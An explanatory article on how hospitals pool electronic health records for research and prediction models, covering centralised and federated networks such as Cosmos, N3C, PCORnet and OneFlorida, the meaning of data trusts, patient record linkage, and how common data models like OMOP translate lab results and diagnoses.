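# Pooling hospital records for clinical AI: data trusts, federated research networks, and what multi-site data can support

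## Why do hospitals pool their records, and what are the ways of doing it?

Pooling hospital records means using patient data from several hospitals or health systems together, usually for medical research and increasingly to build software that predicts patient outcomes. Some hospitals copy their records into one shared database. Others keep their records on their own systems and answer outside queries or help train a shared model without handing over their data. The largest networks cover hundreds of millions of people. Researchers call each contributing hospital or health system a site.

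### What the records contain

Hospitals pool electronic health records (EHRs), the digital files that a hospital or practice keeps on each patient. An EHR holds the patient's medical history, diagnoses, treatments and outcomes, and sometimes, according to *Secondary use of health records for prediction, detection, and treatment planning*, details of family and social support. Staff write it to look after the patient and to get the hospital paid. The National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences at the US National Institutes of Health (NCATS, 2025) describes the systems that house these records as "meant for clinical care and business practices, not research", and often incompatible with one another. Training a model on these records is therefore a secondary use, meaning a use other than treating the patient.

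The purpose a record was created for affects what it contains. Most American hospitals report diagnoses in a coding system called ICD-10-CM. Yadaw, Sid and colleagues (2026) point out in *Systematic identification of rare disease patients in electronic health records* that such systems exist primarily for billing and business assessment. *Methodological challenges in studying disease processes using observational cohort data* adds that records tied to payment may describe a person's condition inaccurately, and that sicker people are overrepresented in the data. Someone whose kidneys are failing without symptoms may have no kidney test on file, so a missing result is poor evidence of healthy kidneys.

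### Training and testing a prediction model

A clinical prediction model turns facts in a record into a probability. Suppose a team wants to predict which patients with diabetes and reduced kidney function will go into kidney failure within two years. It gathers the records of past patients whose outcome it already knows: their age, their blood pressure, the level of creatinine in their blood (a waste product that healthy kidneys clear) and whether kidney failure followed. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the model multiplies each fact by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a risk between 0 and 1:

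risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁ × age + b₂ × creatinine + …))

Training means adjusting the weights (b₀, b₁ and so on, also called parameters) until the predicted risks match the patients' actual outcomes as closely as possible. A neural network has far more parameters but is trained on the same principle.

A model can fit its training patients too closely, picking up chance patterns specific to that group. The team therefore tests it on patients left out of training. Here are five invented test patients.

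| Patient | Predicted risk | Kidney failure within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | yes |
| Carl | 40% | no |
| Ben | 30% | yes |
| Dina | 20% | no |
| Emil | 10% | no |

Ranking is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. Two patients here had kidney failure and three did not, which makes six pairs of one patient with kidney failure and one without. Ana ranks above all three patients without kidney failure. Ben ranks above Dina and Emil but below Carl. The model therefore ranks five of the six pairs correctly, for an AUROC of about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

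Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which outcomes occur. The five risks add up to 1.8 expected cases, and two occurred. That is close, but a real test would need many more patients and would look at low and high risks separately. A model can rank patients well and still give doctors misleading percentages. If every prediction were halved, the order and the AUROC would stay the same, but the risks would add up to only 0.9 expected cases. A clinic that refers everyone above 25% to a kidney specialist would refer Ana, Carl and Ben using the original predictions, but only Ana using the halved ones, and Ben's kidneys would fail without a referral.

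Patients held back for testing from the same hospital share the same laboratory, coding habits and local population as those used to build the model. External validation is a harder test because it uses patients from a site that contributed no data to the model. Van Maurik, Doodeman and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Development and Validation of Clinical Prediction Models in Secondary Care Settings*, call for testing in the specific population where doctors intend to use the model. They note that many models come from specialist referral centres but would be most useful in general hospitals, where patients are more mixed and good test data are scarce.

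### Why one hospital is often too few

Rare diseases are the clearest reason to pool records. The United States defines a disease as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people, which Yadaw and colleagues calculate as roughly 6 in every 10,000. A hospital with 100,000 patients would therefore expect no more than about 60 with any one rare disease, and many of the more than 10,000 rare diseases are much rarer than the threshold. In N3C, a national database run by NCATS, the same team identified 316,836 people with an earlier rare-disease diagnosis among 4.8 million COVID-19 patients, enough to compare deaths and hospital stays across 21 classes of rare disease.

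Patients with a rare condition also tend to live far apart. For this reason, researchers used the US research network PCORnet to compare surgery with additional medication for Lennox-Gastaut syndrome, a severe form of epilepsy. Even with a large network, the right patients are hard to identify consistently because the definition of the syndrome is complex and has changed over time.

The same shortage arises when a disease is common but the outcome is rare. Suppose three hospitals want to build the kidney model. The city hospital has 4,000 suitable patients, of whom 120 developed kidney failure within two years. The coastal hospital has 1,500 patients and 45 cases, and the rural hospital has 300 patients and 6 cases. Six cases are far too few to set several weights reliably, so the rural hospital must either join the others or use a model built elsewhere.

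If a rural hospital imports a city hospital's model, it gets one trained without any rural patients. Von Gerich, Chomutare and colleagues (2025), in *A rapid review on the application of common data models in healthcare*, warn that training on a single source risks biased results, which can harm the most vulnerable groups. With records from several sites, a team can train on more varied patients or hold out one site for external validation.

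*Opportunities and Challenges in Using National EHR Networks for AI* (Kukhareva, Gouripeddi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 American networks and concluded that national data have the advantage for rare outcomes, for spotting risk early and for questions that need varied patients. But where an outcome depends heavily on local routines or documentation, a model built at one hospital may do better, and a national model usually needs recalibrating before local use. The review also found 34 prediction models and similar algorithms built on these networks, of which only four (according to the text) or six (according to the accompanying table) had reached patient care or a prospective test in it.

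### Three arrangements

In a centralised pool, the three hospitals copy their records into one database. Patient-level data leave each hospital, so a row might contain one patient's creatinine result and its date. Hospitals normally de-identify the data by removing names and other direct identifiers, though a determined person may still be able to trace some records to a patient.

Cosmos, the pool run by the EHR vendor Epic Systems, is a well-documented example. Epic's *Cosmos Governance* states that patient identifiers are removed before any data move. According to Howat, Martell and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Real-World Evidence Generation*, encrypted documents then go to Epic's host, and the company stores the data centrally in Verona, Wisconsin. A scrambled patient code lets Epic merge the files of someone treated in two places, and about a quarter of the patients have records from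 exactly two organisations. Epic keeps two versions of the data. One has exact dates and postcodes, but users see only summaries of it, with any count from 1 to 10 shown as "10 or fewer". The other has shifted dates and no location finer than a US state, and users with special training can read it line by line in a secure data environment, a controlled computer system that they cannot take rows out of.

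The operator of a pool therefore holds more data than any researcher sees. In N3C, another centralised pool, the contractor Axle Informatics prepares the incoming records and a second contractor, Palantir, runs the environment where researchers work, according to NCATS's *National Clinical Cohort Collaborative (N3C) Community Forum* (July 2026). The raw records stay outside that environment. Each project receives only the subset it has approval for, and only reviewed aggregate results may leave.

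A pool is the most convenient arrangement for the kidney team, which can inspect odd values, correct them and try any type of model. But everyone depends on one installation. According to NCATS's *N3C Community Forum* (January 2026), N3C went offline on 27 September 2025 because the US health department was consolidating its computer platforms, not because of its performance. Staff saved the harmonised data and backed up nearly all the projects, but more than 190 earlier data releases were not moved to the new platform, which made studies that relied on them harder to repeat. The platform reopened on 2 March 2026, as Case Western Reserve University's *N3C Platform has Officially Reopened* (2026) announced, and NCATS now plans to split it into separate, portable parts.

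A federated network leaves the records where they are and sends the analysis to each hospital. Each hospital first translates its records into a common data model, a fixed set of tables and codes, so that the same analysis code runs everywhere. In the usual layout, diagrammed by OHDSI (2022), an international research community, each partner keeps its records behind its own firewall, runs the same pre-specified analysis, and sends summary statistics to a shared store of results. The kidney team would ask how many of these patients had kidney failure within two years and get back 120 of 4,000, 45 of 1,500 and 6 of 300, for a total of 171 of 5,800, or 2.9%. It could also ask each hospital to estimate how strongly creatinine predicts kidney failure, then average the three estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Or it could send out a finished model and ask each hospital for the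 model's AUROC and calibration on its own patients.

Here, only totals and estimates leave the hospital, and the coordinators and the study team can see them. Staff at each site still see their own patients' records. With the right agreements, they can also search those records for suitable patients and invite them into studies, as PCORnet (2026) describes. Small totals need care because a count of one or two in a small town can identify a person. Under Cosmos's masking rule, the rural hospital's count of 6 would appear as "10 or fewer".

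Milne, Sheehan and colleagues (2022) give a further argument for federation in *A concentric circles view of health data relations*. Hospitals collect data under different promises to patients and different local rules. A central database has to bring all of these under one set of rules, which may mean asking patients for consent again, while a federated network can leave each site's rules in place. However, a researcher who receives only totals from the network cannot open a strange record to see what went wrong, and a few totals are not enough to train a complicated model.

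Federated learning addresses that last limit. Each hospital trains the same model on its own records and sends the adjusted parameters to a coordinator, which combines them and returns the result for another round. For the kidney model, the rural hospital sends a list of numbers, such as the new weight on creatinine. The coordinator sees these updates, and every participating site normally receives the combined model. No one outside the hospital reads a patient's record, although parameters can sometimes reveal information about patients. Von Gerich and colleagues report that the approach has had limited practical use in clinics so far.

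### The main networks

PCORnet is a federated American network of eight member networks. One of them, OneFlorida+, grew up around a regional data trust, which is an organisation or agreement that manages several contributors' data under shared rules. PCORnet's *Population Insights* counts 53.7 million patients with a face-to-face visit and a recorded diagnosis in 2025. OHDSI links databases that use the OMOP common data model. It has over 974 million patient records, according to OHDSI's *Collaborator Spotlight*, and sources in 54 countries, according to Columbia DBMI's *OHDSI*. Cosmos holds data on 310 million patients from 2,334 hospitals and 51,900 clinics, according to Epic's *Cosmos*. N3C began as a COVID-19 database and is expanding to other diseases. More than 90 institutions helped to build it, according to NCATS's *National Clinical Cohort Collaborative (N3C)*. Its December 2025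 release contained over 19.8 million patients, according to *More common than we thought*, a study of a connective-tissue disorder.

Ranking these totals by size would mean little, because PCORnet's covers one year of visits, while the Cosmos total includes people whose last visit was years ago.

The European Health Data Space is a law that entered into force in March 2025. Its rules on secondary use will apply to most kinds of health data, including EHRs, from March 2029. Researchers will then need a permit from a health data access body and will have to work inside secure environments, according to the European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)*.

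Under any of these arrangements, a hospital deciding whether to rely on the kidney model still needs to know whether the three hospitals may use their patients' records for this purpose. It also needs to know whether anyone can show the data's provenance, meaning where each record came from, under what permission, and what happened to it on the way. A fourth hospital would also need to know whether the model will work there, since the training data did not include its patients or reflect how it keeps records.

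## What is a regional data trust, and who runs it?

The University of Florida runs the OneFlorida Data Trust, the regional data trust behind PCORnet's OneFlorida+ network, for hospitals across the state. It is not a trust in the legal sense, which affects what the people in charge owe to patients.

### Two meanings of "data trust"

In law, a trust is an arrangement in which a trustee holds something for the benefit of other people. Delacroix and Lawrence (2019), in *Bottom-up data Trusts*, propose applying this arrangement to rights over personal data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights to see the data an organisation holds about them, to have it erased in some circumstances and to move some of it elsewhere. Few people use these rights, and one person has little bargaining power. Under the proposal, many people would place their rights with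 an independent trustee, who would exercise them on the group's behalf and negotiate the terms on which hospitals, companies or researchers may use the data.

The trustee would owe those people a fiduciary duty, meaning undivided loyalty to their interests. This is stricter than the ordinary duty to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm. If a drug company got access to patients' records on poor terms, a patient suing under the ordinary duty would have to prove that someone was careless. In a legal trust, the trustee would have to show that he or she had acted loyally, prudently and impartially, and a court could enforce the trust. A trustee may draw a fee but may not otherwise profit, so Delacroix and Lawrence would exclude any company with a business interest in the data from the role.

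They see a particular use for this in medicine. Patients usually consent to one study at a time, often while facing a serious diagnosis. The terms vary so much between studies that researchers struggle to combine the data. People could instead choose a trust while they are healthy, either one that shares data freely with medical researchers or a more cautious one, and could switch later.

Lawyers disagree about whether data can be held in a legal trust. A 2019 report for the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, argued that they cannot, because data are not property. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a trust holds rights, and that trustees commonly hold bank accounts, which are only rights to payment from a bank. That is a good answer, but they concede a more practical difficulty. Under the GDPR, people can appoint a non-profit body to bring complaints and court claims for them, but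 in 2019 people could not transfer their rights to see, erase or move data. Researchers can also refuse to erase data if doing so would seriously impair the study. Without a change in the law, a patients' trustee would have little bargaining power.

"Data trust" also has a looser meaning, popularised by Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti's 2017 report to the UK government on artificial intelligence. They describe data trusts as sets of relationships for sharing data under a repeatable framework, "not legal entities or institutions" (quoted in Paprica, Sutherland and colleagues, 2020, *Essential requirements for establishing and operating data trusts*). Delacroix and Lawrence accept that such frameworks help organisations share data responsibly, but discuss them under a heading about "trust" as a marketing tool.

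Paprica and colleagues used the looser meaning. In December 2019, 19 people from 15 Canadian organisations and initiatives, most of which worked with public-sector health data, met for six hours in Toronto and arrived at 12 essential requirements for a data trust. For example, a trust must have legal authority to collect, hold and share its data, and it must state its purpose and keep reassessing its risks. Users must complete training and sign an agreement that sets out the consequences of breaking the rules. The trust must also involve the public early and continuously. Its governing body answers to the organisations that supply the data, the researchers who use them and the public, but none of the requirements gives it a trustee's duty of undivided loyalty to patients.

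A larger group later tested the requirements on 23 organisations and expanded the list to 15 requirements, which now form part of a Canadian national standard. Paprica, Crichlow and colleagues (2023) explain in *Essential requirements for the governance and management of data trusts, data repositories* that the group also stopped using "data trust" as a general label. Authors were increasingly reserving the term for legal trusts, and members of a public advisory council disliked it because people could think it had to do with financial services.

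Some arrangements fall in between. Milne, Sorbie and Dixon-Woods (2021), in *What can data trusts for health research learn from participatory governance*, describe the Michigan BioTrust, which manages dried blood spots from newborn babies. The state health department has a fiduciary duty to use the spots to benefit public health, including the health of the population they came from. A community board meets twice a year to advise on their use, but there is little published evidence of its effect. Milne and colleagues warn that giving participants seats on a committee can become a token gesture unless they are chosen by clear criteria and have a clear role in decisions.

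### How OneFlorida works

OneFlorida is based on contracts rather than trust law. *The OneFlorida Data Trust* (Hogan, Shenkman and colleagues, 2022) describes a single repository at the University of Florida covering 17.2 million people who have received care in the state since January 2012. Ten health systems, from Miami to Tallahassee, send data from the electronic health records of 9.9 million patients. Claims, the bills that providers send to insurers, cover 9 million people, including everyone in Florida's Medicaid programme (public insurance for people on low incomes). The trust also holds death records, tumour details for 87,179 cancer patients, and birth certificates that link mothers to their babies.

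The network has since expanded beyond Florida and calls itself OneFlorida+. Its current size is unclear. The network's own description, OneFlorida+ (2022), gave a total of 19.1 million patients, although its figures for Florida, Georgia and Alabama add up to 19.9 million. In June 2024, the UAMS Translational Research Institute, part of a partner university in Arkansas, reported 20 million patients and 22 hospitals. Florida State University, a founding partner, gives higher totals on two undated pages, with over 21 million in *Health Data Repository* and 23 million in *OneFlorida+*. These totals seem to be cumulative since 2012. PCORnet's *Network Spotlight* counts 4.4 million patients for 2024 alone.

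Each health system signs a data-use agreement with the University of Florida, in which it commits to send data in PCORnet's format and to add new items as that format expands. A separate memorandum records their intention to do research together. The university also has agreements with the state's Medicaid agency and health department. Patients are not parties to any of these contracts, and American privacy law lets a hospital share this kind of data for research without each patient's authorisation. Privacy law, ethics review and whatever terms the hospitals insist on protect patients, but OneFlorida has no trustee whom a patient could sue for putting researchers' interests first.

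The hospitals send a limited data set, as defined by the US health privacy law HIPAA. It leaves out 16 of the 18 types of identifier that HIPAA lists, including names, telephone numbers and medical record numbers, but can keep dates and locations smaller than a state. The team building the kidney model might therefore see that a woman born on 4 March 1961 had a creatinine test on 12 June 2019 and lives in a particular postcode area. The team needs the exact test date to check whether her kidneys failed in the following two years. But a birth date and a small area also make a person easier to trace, so the law still treats the data as protected health information. For 70% of its patients, the trust has a nine-digit postcode, which is precise enough to place a home in a census tract.

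Keeping names out also simplified the paperwork, because a limited data set requires only a data-use agreement, not the more demanding contract HIPAA prescribes for firms handling identifiable records. The one large exception is Medicaid claims, which reach the university with patients fully identified, under separate agreements with the state, according to OneFlorida+.

US universities and hospitals have ethics boards, called institutional review boards, that approve research on people. The University of Florida's board approved the trust as a "data bank". That approval covers only the repository, so researchers need separate approval for each study that uses individual records from it. The board also requires regular security reviews. An executive committee oversees the trust and reports all of its activity to the board every quarter. The committee includes patients, clinicians, health-system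 leaders, researchers and directors of state agencies. According to the *Results Summary* from PCORI, the institute that funds PCORnet, the university paid eight community members to comment on studies, and one of them had a vote on the committee that managed the network. Patients therefore have some say, but the same university stores the data, coordinates the network and hosts the ethics board that supervises the trust.

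Only an honest broker, someone independent of the research team, can turn a patient code back into a name. According to *Establishing the role of honest broker*, a review of practice at ten institutions, brokers also check that researchers use the data only for purposes an ethics board has approved. In OneFlorida, each health system has its own brokers, who can identify only that system's patients and only for an approved study. If the kidney team wanted to invite patients from an Orlando hospital into a trial, it would have to go through the broker there. Hogan and colleagues report that the hospitals wanted this control so that no researcher could contact their patients without their involvement.

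Brokers also check what leaves the hospital. Whenever a hospital changes the data it extracts, a broker reviews the new file and the hospital signs a form confirming that it complies with HIPAA and the ethics approval. Software at the university then compares the file's column headings with those of earlier files to catch items that should not be there.

### From application to delivery

If the kidney team applies to OneFlorida, it first needs to know whether the trust has enough suitable patients. The team can use a self-service search tool that returns only counts and summaries, or ask staff to run a preliminary query. OneFlorida+ reported answering over 100 queries a year, in two to three weeks on average.

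If the numbers look good, the team formally requests individual records and obtains ethics approval for its study, according to the data-sharing statement of *Identifying sex-specific sub-phenotypes of Alzheimer's disease progression using longitudinal electronic health records*. *Do patients at high risk for Hepatitis C receive recommended testing?*, another study that used the trust, reports that every request also goes through scientific review. An analyst at the university then writes the code to extract the relevant patients' records, often with advice from a faculty member who knows the data.

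The team receives a limited data set. The University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB), a partner in the network, tells its researchers that the price depends on the project's scope and that they can download the data with assistance. Cosmos and N3C, by contrast, keep patient-level rows inside their own systems. Once a copy has left OneFlorida, the trust has to rely much more on the researchers to follow the rules.

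### Why Florida chose one database

Hogan and colleagues estimate that the centralised design costs each partner $183,000 a year, compared with $2.0 million for a federated one. In a federated design, every hospital needs its own research database and staff who know the coding standards, and many of the Florida partners had neither. University hospitals usually spread these costs over several funding sources, especially a large federal research grant that community hospitals cannot get. In the centralised design, the University of Florida could do this work once for all the partners.

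The estimate uses the consortium's own spending on staff and technology. The lower figure is therefore based on a working system, while the higher one is a projection by the people who run that system for one that nobody built. A hospital that already had a research database would also save less. The elevenfold difference deserves some caution, but a small clinic would plausibly find the federated design far more expensive.

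OneFlorida is still part of a federated network, PCORnet. PCORnet sends its queries to the University of Florida, whose staff answer for all the Florida partners, but it checks the quality of each partner's data separately.

### Matching patients without names

Many people appear in more than one of OneFlorida's sources. A woman might have a hospital record in Tampa and a Medicaid file at the state agency, and the university has to match the two without having her name from the hospital. It does this with a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, and working backwards from the string to the text is impractical.

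Each hospital runs the software on its own computers and sends only the codes it produces. The software might turn "maria lopez 1961-03-04" into a code beginning "7c1e". If the Medicaid file produces the same code, the university links the two records. But if a clerk typed "lopes" in one record, the two codes look completely different, and the link fails unless the software also tries other combinations of details. In 2022 OneFlorida was also introducing a newer system from Datavant, which PCORnet had chosen for all its members. The Datavant software gives the same patient a different code at each health system, so a thief who stole one health system's codes could not use them to find the same people elsewhere.

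Precision is the share of links that join records of the same person. OneFlorida's is 0.97 to 0.99, so one to three links in every 100 join records of different people. Recall is the share of true matches that the software finds. OneFlorida's is about 0.75, so the software misses about one in four.

Those misses affect the headline total. The trust reaches 17.2 million by adding 9.9 million people with EHR data to 9.0 million with claims and subtracting the 1.7 million it has linked across both. If those 1.7 million are only 75% of the true overlap, then

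true overlap = 1.7 million / 0.75 ≈ 2.27 million

missed links = 2.27 million − 1.7 million ≈ 0.57 million

About 0.57 million people would then be counted twice, and the real number would be nearer 16.6 million. Hogan and colleagues also give a range of 75–85% for recall, and at 85% the number of people counted twice falls to 0.3 million. They acknowledge that the true total is probably slightly lower than 17.2 million. The calculation leaves out people whose records at two hospitals failed to link.

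Duplicate patient codes can make a prediction model's test results look better than they should. Suppose the kidney team randomly assigns 80% of codes to training and 20% to testing. Someone with two codes has a 32% chance of having one in each set (0.8 × 0.2, doubled because either code could be the one in the test set). If the team used the whole database, roughly 180,000 people would be in both sets, and the model would be tested on patients whose histories were partly in the training data.

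A missed link can also hide the outcome. If a woman's creatinine results are in her hospital record but her dialysis appears only in her Medicaid claims, the team would wrongly count her as not having kidney failure. Duplicates make up around 3% of the total, so neither problem is likely to ruin a model built on the whole population. The share could be much higher in a study of Medicaid patients, who are more likely to have records in both places.

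### A national database and a city scheme

The federal government controls N3C. When the database started in 2020, each contributing institution signed a data transfer agreement with NCATS, whose data access committee ruled on every project's request. Federal control carries a risk, as the health department showed when it shut N3C down for five months. By contrast, a hospital in OneFlorida deals with a university in its own state, and partners sit on the committee that oversees the trust. OneFlorida is less exposed to such federal decisions, though it depends heavily on one university and on outside research funding.

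In November 2025 Barts Health, a group of public hospitals in London, announced that it would join other teaching hospitals in the city to create a single data infrastructure called Health Data for London. (Barts is an "NHS trust", which is a public body that runs health services, not a data trust.) The campaign group Keep Our NHS Public describes the plan and its background in *Who has access to our health data?* The hospitals' data are fragmented, which Barts described as a disadvantage against Oxford and Cambridge. The new scheme will build on a Barts platform that already gives researchers access to anonymised records of over three million people.

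It also appears to be part of a wider London strategy that splits the work between two parts of the health service. North East London stores identifiable records and replaces patients' identities with codes. North West London receives the data without identifiers and runs the platform that researchers use. A regional body in London therefore collects patients' names, which would stay in the hospital in Florida.

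Keep Our NHS Public objects that promoters of these schemes stress growth and competitiveness in the life sciences, and that "research" now often includes commercial work. It asks who is gaining access, how far private companies can use the data and how this will affect privacy and public trust. The promoters say that innovation will improve care and point to early consultation with Londoners. The North West London platform also follows national rules that require staff to vet users, check that projects are ethical and control what leaves the system.

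These rules reasonably address worries about security, but they do less to settle the argument over commercial use, because a company could pass every check and still do work that many patients would not support. The campaigners do not show that anyone has misused London's data, and they say they do not try to answer the questions their paper raises. A legal trustee would have to decide whether a company's project was in the patients' interests, and defend that decision in court if patients challenged it.

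## What does a common data model do to a hospital's records?

A common data model standardizes the tables and codes in hospital records so that one program can run at many hospitals. Every hospital stores its laboratory results, for example, in a table with the same name and columns. Each test, drug or disease also has the same code at every hospital.

A program needs both the tables and the test codes to match across hospitals. Suppose the kidney team asks for every patient's creatinine results. If the city hospital keeps them in a table called LAB_RES and the coastal hospital uses one called PathResults, the program stops with an error at one hospital. If the tables match but one hospital labels the test CREA and the other CR-S, the program runs normally but finds no creatinine results at one hospital. The second failure is more dangerous because people may not notice it.

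Engineers convert a hospital's records by copying them out of the hospital's system, translating them and writing them into the new tables, a process called "extract, transform, load". They use published code systems. SNOMED CT covers clinical findings and procedures in fine detail, LOINC covers tests and measurements, and RxNorm covers drugs. The ICD codes that hospitals use for billing sort diseases into broader categories. Von Gerich and colleagues reviewed 69 conversion projects and found that ICD-10 was the most common code system in the original records, while SNOMED CT was the most common after conversion.

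### Four common data models

OHDSI maintains OMOP for studies of large populations across many databases and countries. OMOP stores each fact about a patient as a row in a table for that type of fact. Diagnoses go into one table, drugs into another and laboratory results into a third called "measurement". Facts that fit nowhere else go into a table called "observation". Each row holds a standard code, and "source" columns can hold the hospital's original code, unit and value. The *FHIR to OMOP FHIR IG*, a guide from the international standards body HL7, lists these columns as optional.

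OMOP's layout suits counting and comparing groups but makes questions about one patient laborious to answer. In *PRomop*, Blum, Ferger-Andrews and Labkoff (2026) calculate that checking patients against 20 entry criteria for a clinical trial takes 27 to 39 joins, steps that match rows in one table with rows in another. They propose adding one 304-column summary row per patient. Blum's company runs a service based on that design.

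The PCORnet model is based on one that the US Food and Drug Administration developed to monitor drug safety. It stays closer to American source records. A diagnosis keeps the ICD code that the hospital gave it, and a second column records which code system it belongs to. Hospitals therefore have less to translate, but an analyst has to list both the ICD-9 and the ICD-10 codes for a disease to find everyone who has it.

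Researchers in Boston created i2b2 to find and count patients who might suit a study. It puts nearly all clinical facts into one long table, in which each row has a patient, a date, a code and sometimes a value. A hospital can load its own codes and arrange them in a tree that researchers browse. This makes i2b2 easy to adapt, but two hospitals that use it may share no codes, so a network of i2b2 sites still has to agree on a common set.

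CLIF is a data model for intensive care only. In *A Common Longitudinal Intensive Care Unit data Format (CLIF)*, Rojas, Lyons and colleagues (2024) explain that general models do not prioritize the data intensive care needs, and that hospitals' converted databases often leave out ventilator settings. Doctors and data scientists from eight US health systems therefore designed 23 tables around the way they work, with separate ones for breathing support, dialysis and drugs given by continuous infusion. Fields ending in "_category" allow only a short list of standard values, while fields ending in "_name" keep the hospital's own label, so anyone can check the translation. For example, a test that one hospital calls "UCM_LAB HEMOGLOBIN - AUTOMATED" has the category "Hemoglobin".

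| Model | Main purpose | What it keeps of the original |
|---|---|---|
| OMOP | Population studies across many databases | Original codes, units and values, in optional columns |
| PCORnet | Studies across US health systems | The hospital's own ICD codes, with optional columns for other original values |
| i2b2 | Finding and counting suitable patients | Local codes, if the hospital chooses to load them |
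| CLIF | Intensive-care research | The hospital's own labels, beside the standard categories |

The kidney team would probably choose OMOP or PCORnet. Most of its patients are never in intensive care, so CLIF would miss them.

### One glucose result from two hospitals

A blood glucose test shows how the translation works. The city hospital reports a result of 99 mg/dL under its local code GLU. A partner hospital abroad reports 5.5 mmol/L under the code P-GLUC.

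First, someone who knows each laboratory has to match its local code to LOINC. Find-A-Code's *Glucose* lists two candidates. Code 2345-7 is for glucose in serum or plasma measured as mass per volume, which fits the city hospital. Code 14749-6 is for the same substance measured in moles per volume, which fits the hospital abroad. A fasting sample can have its own code, 1558-6, but if the local label does not record whether the patient had fasted, the hospital has to use the general code.

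The next step is to convert the units. A mole is a fixed number of molecules, and a mole of glucose weighs 180.156 grams, according to Find-A-Code's entry on converting glucose units. One millimole therefore weighs 180.156 milligrams. There are ten decilitres in a litre, so:

5.5 mmol/L × 180.156 mg/mmol ÷ 10 dL/L ≈ 99.1 mg/dL

The two patients have nearly the same blood glucose. The small difference comes from rounding, because the laboratory abroad reports to one decimal place, so "5.5" could mean anything from about 98 to 100 mg/dL.

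The result can now go into OMOP's measurement table. OMOP has its own ID number for every code and unit, so the first and third rows below would hold numbers instead of names.

| OMOP column | City hospital | Hospital abroad, unconverted | Hospital abroad, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| measurement_concept_id | LOINC 2345-7 | LOINC 14749-6 | LOINC 2345-7 |
| value_as_number | 99 | 5.5 | 99.1 |
| unit_concept_id | mg/dL | mmol/L | mg/dL |
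| measurement_source_value | GLU | P-GLUC | P-GLUC |
| value_source_value | 99 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| unit_source_value | mg/dL | mmol/L | mmol/L |

The unconverted version is valid. OMOP has no recommended unit for any measurement, according to HL7's *StructureDefinition Measurement definitions*, and a hospital need only identify the unit it used. Both hospitals can therefore follow the rules while their numbers for the same glucose level differ by a factor of 18. A program that looks only for code 2345-7 will miss the results from the hospital abroad. One that looks for both codes but ignores the unit column will read 5.5 mmol/L as 5.5 mg/dL, a level low enough to be a medical emergency.

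OHDSI's members have discussed how to standardize measurement units for years. A forum thread, *Harmonizing measurement numeric values and units*, recommends that all hospitals convert each type of measurement to the same unit as they load it. Another thread, *Converting lab results into preferred unit at ETL time*, includes a short query that multiplies each value by the conversion factor for its test and unit. A hospital that converts glucose results to mg/dL must also change the LOINC code, because 14749-6 would be wrong for that unit. The kidney team faces the same problem with creatinine, where 1 mg/dL is about 88 µmol/L.

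If the hospital fills in the source columns, they keep all the original information in this example, so an analyst who suspects a mistake can go back to 5.5 mmol/L and repeat the conversion.

### A diagnosis with no exact match

In *Bridging openEHR and OMOP*, Kohler, Boscá and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to detailed clinical entries when they move into the OMOP common data model. They mapped 198 templates from openEHR, a standard for recording care that provides a template for each kind of entry, such as a diagnosis or a blood pressure reading.

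Suppose a cardiologist records that a patient has class IIIb heart failure. The class describes how much symptoms limit the patient's activity. OMOP has a code for heart failure, but its vocabularies have only a single class III, while openEHR separates IIIa from IIIb. Kohler and colleagues therefore mapped both subclasses to class III. The converted records no longer show which subclass a patient had, so a model cannot learn any difference in risk between the two. Where OMOP lacks even a broader code, it uses the code 0, meaning "No matching concept".

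Conversion to OMOP also rearranges the rest of the cardiologist's entry. Only four of the 16 elements in the openEHR template for a diagnosis fit into OMOP's diagnosis table: the name of the condition, the dates it began and ended, and its status. Ten others, including severity, cause, body site and how certain the doctor is, need separate rows in the observation table. The comment goes into a table for notes. OMOP has no place for the time at which a clinician first recognised the condition.

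Each separate row then needs a link back to the diagnosis, with a code for the type of link. OMOP has a suitable standard code only for the link to the cause. For the other links, a program has to work out the relationship from the linked row. OMOP's existing tools support these links so poorly that Kohler and colleagues built them for only one mapping. If a hospital leaves out the row on certainty, a diagnosis the cardiologist marked as suspected will look the same as a confirmed one.

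The status column has room for one value, but a diagnosis can be the reason for admission, the main diagnosis and the cause of death at once. One hospital may record it as the reason for admission and another as the cause of death, and both databases will be valid.

Across all the templates, 25 of the 291 main codes (8.6%) had no standard equivalent in OMOP, and 1,996 of the 2,289 elements (87.2%) had no field of their own in the OMOP table for that kind of entry. The second figure is not the share of a hospital's data that OMOP loses, because it includes elements that OMOP can store in a separate linked row and gives a field that doctors fill in every day the same weight as one they hardly ever use. Much of the gap arises because openEHR's templates have far more fields than OMOP's tables.

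Two of the researchers sit on openEHR's specification board, and the paper recommends that OMOP borrow from openEHR's approach. It also acknowledges that OMOP's tables are deliberately simple, which makes large multi-site studies efficient. The researchers did not test whether the losses change the results of any study or prediction model. The effect could be small for the kidney model, which uses age, blood pressure, creatinine and a clear outcome. It would be larger for a model that depends on how severe or certain a diagnosis was.

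### Databases that have already converted

A database in OMOP format can still need a great deal of translation between code systems. Luo and Li (2025), in *The CRITICAL Records Integrated Standardization Pipeline (CRISP)*, worked with 1.95 billion records of 371,365 patients from four American academic centres. The data were already in OMOP but contained 150,671 different codes from 30 code systems. In the procedures table, 58% of the codes came from the ICD-10 system for hospital procedures, 20% from CPT4, an American billing system, and 15% from SNOMED CT. OMOP accepts several code systems for procedures, so this mix does not necessarily mean that any centre had made a mistake.

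If two centres use different codes for the same operation, a model trained on their records treats it as two unrelated operations, each of which seems to happen at only one centre. Luo and Li's software, CRISP, translates more than 25,000 codes in four of the tables into SNOMED CT. It also converts units and removes the duplicates that appear when two old codes become the same new one. The whole process takes about 20 hours on a computer with 12 processor cores.

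CRISP also removes records whose main code is missing, invalid or 0, roughly 2–5% of records. When a diagnosis or test has no OMOP equivalent, the hospital's engineers give it the code 0, and researchers who never saw the original can then discard it as unusable. CRISP keeps the removed records in an archive with a log, so a team could check what it had lost.

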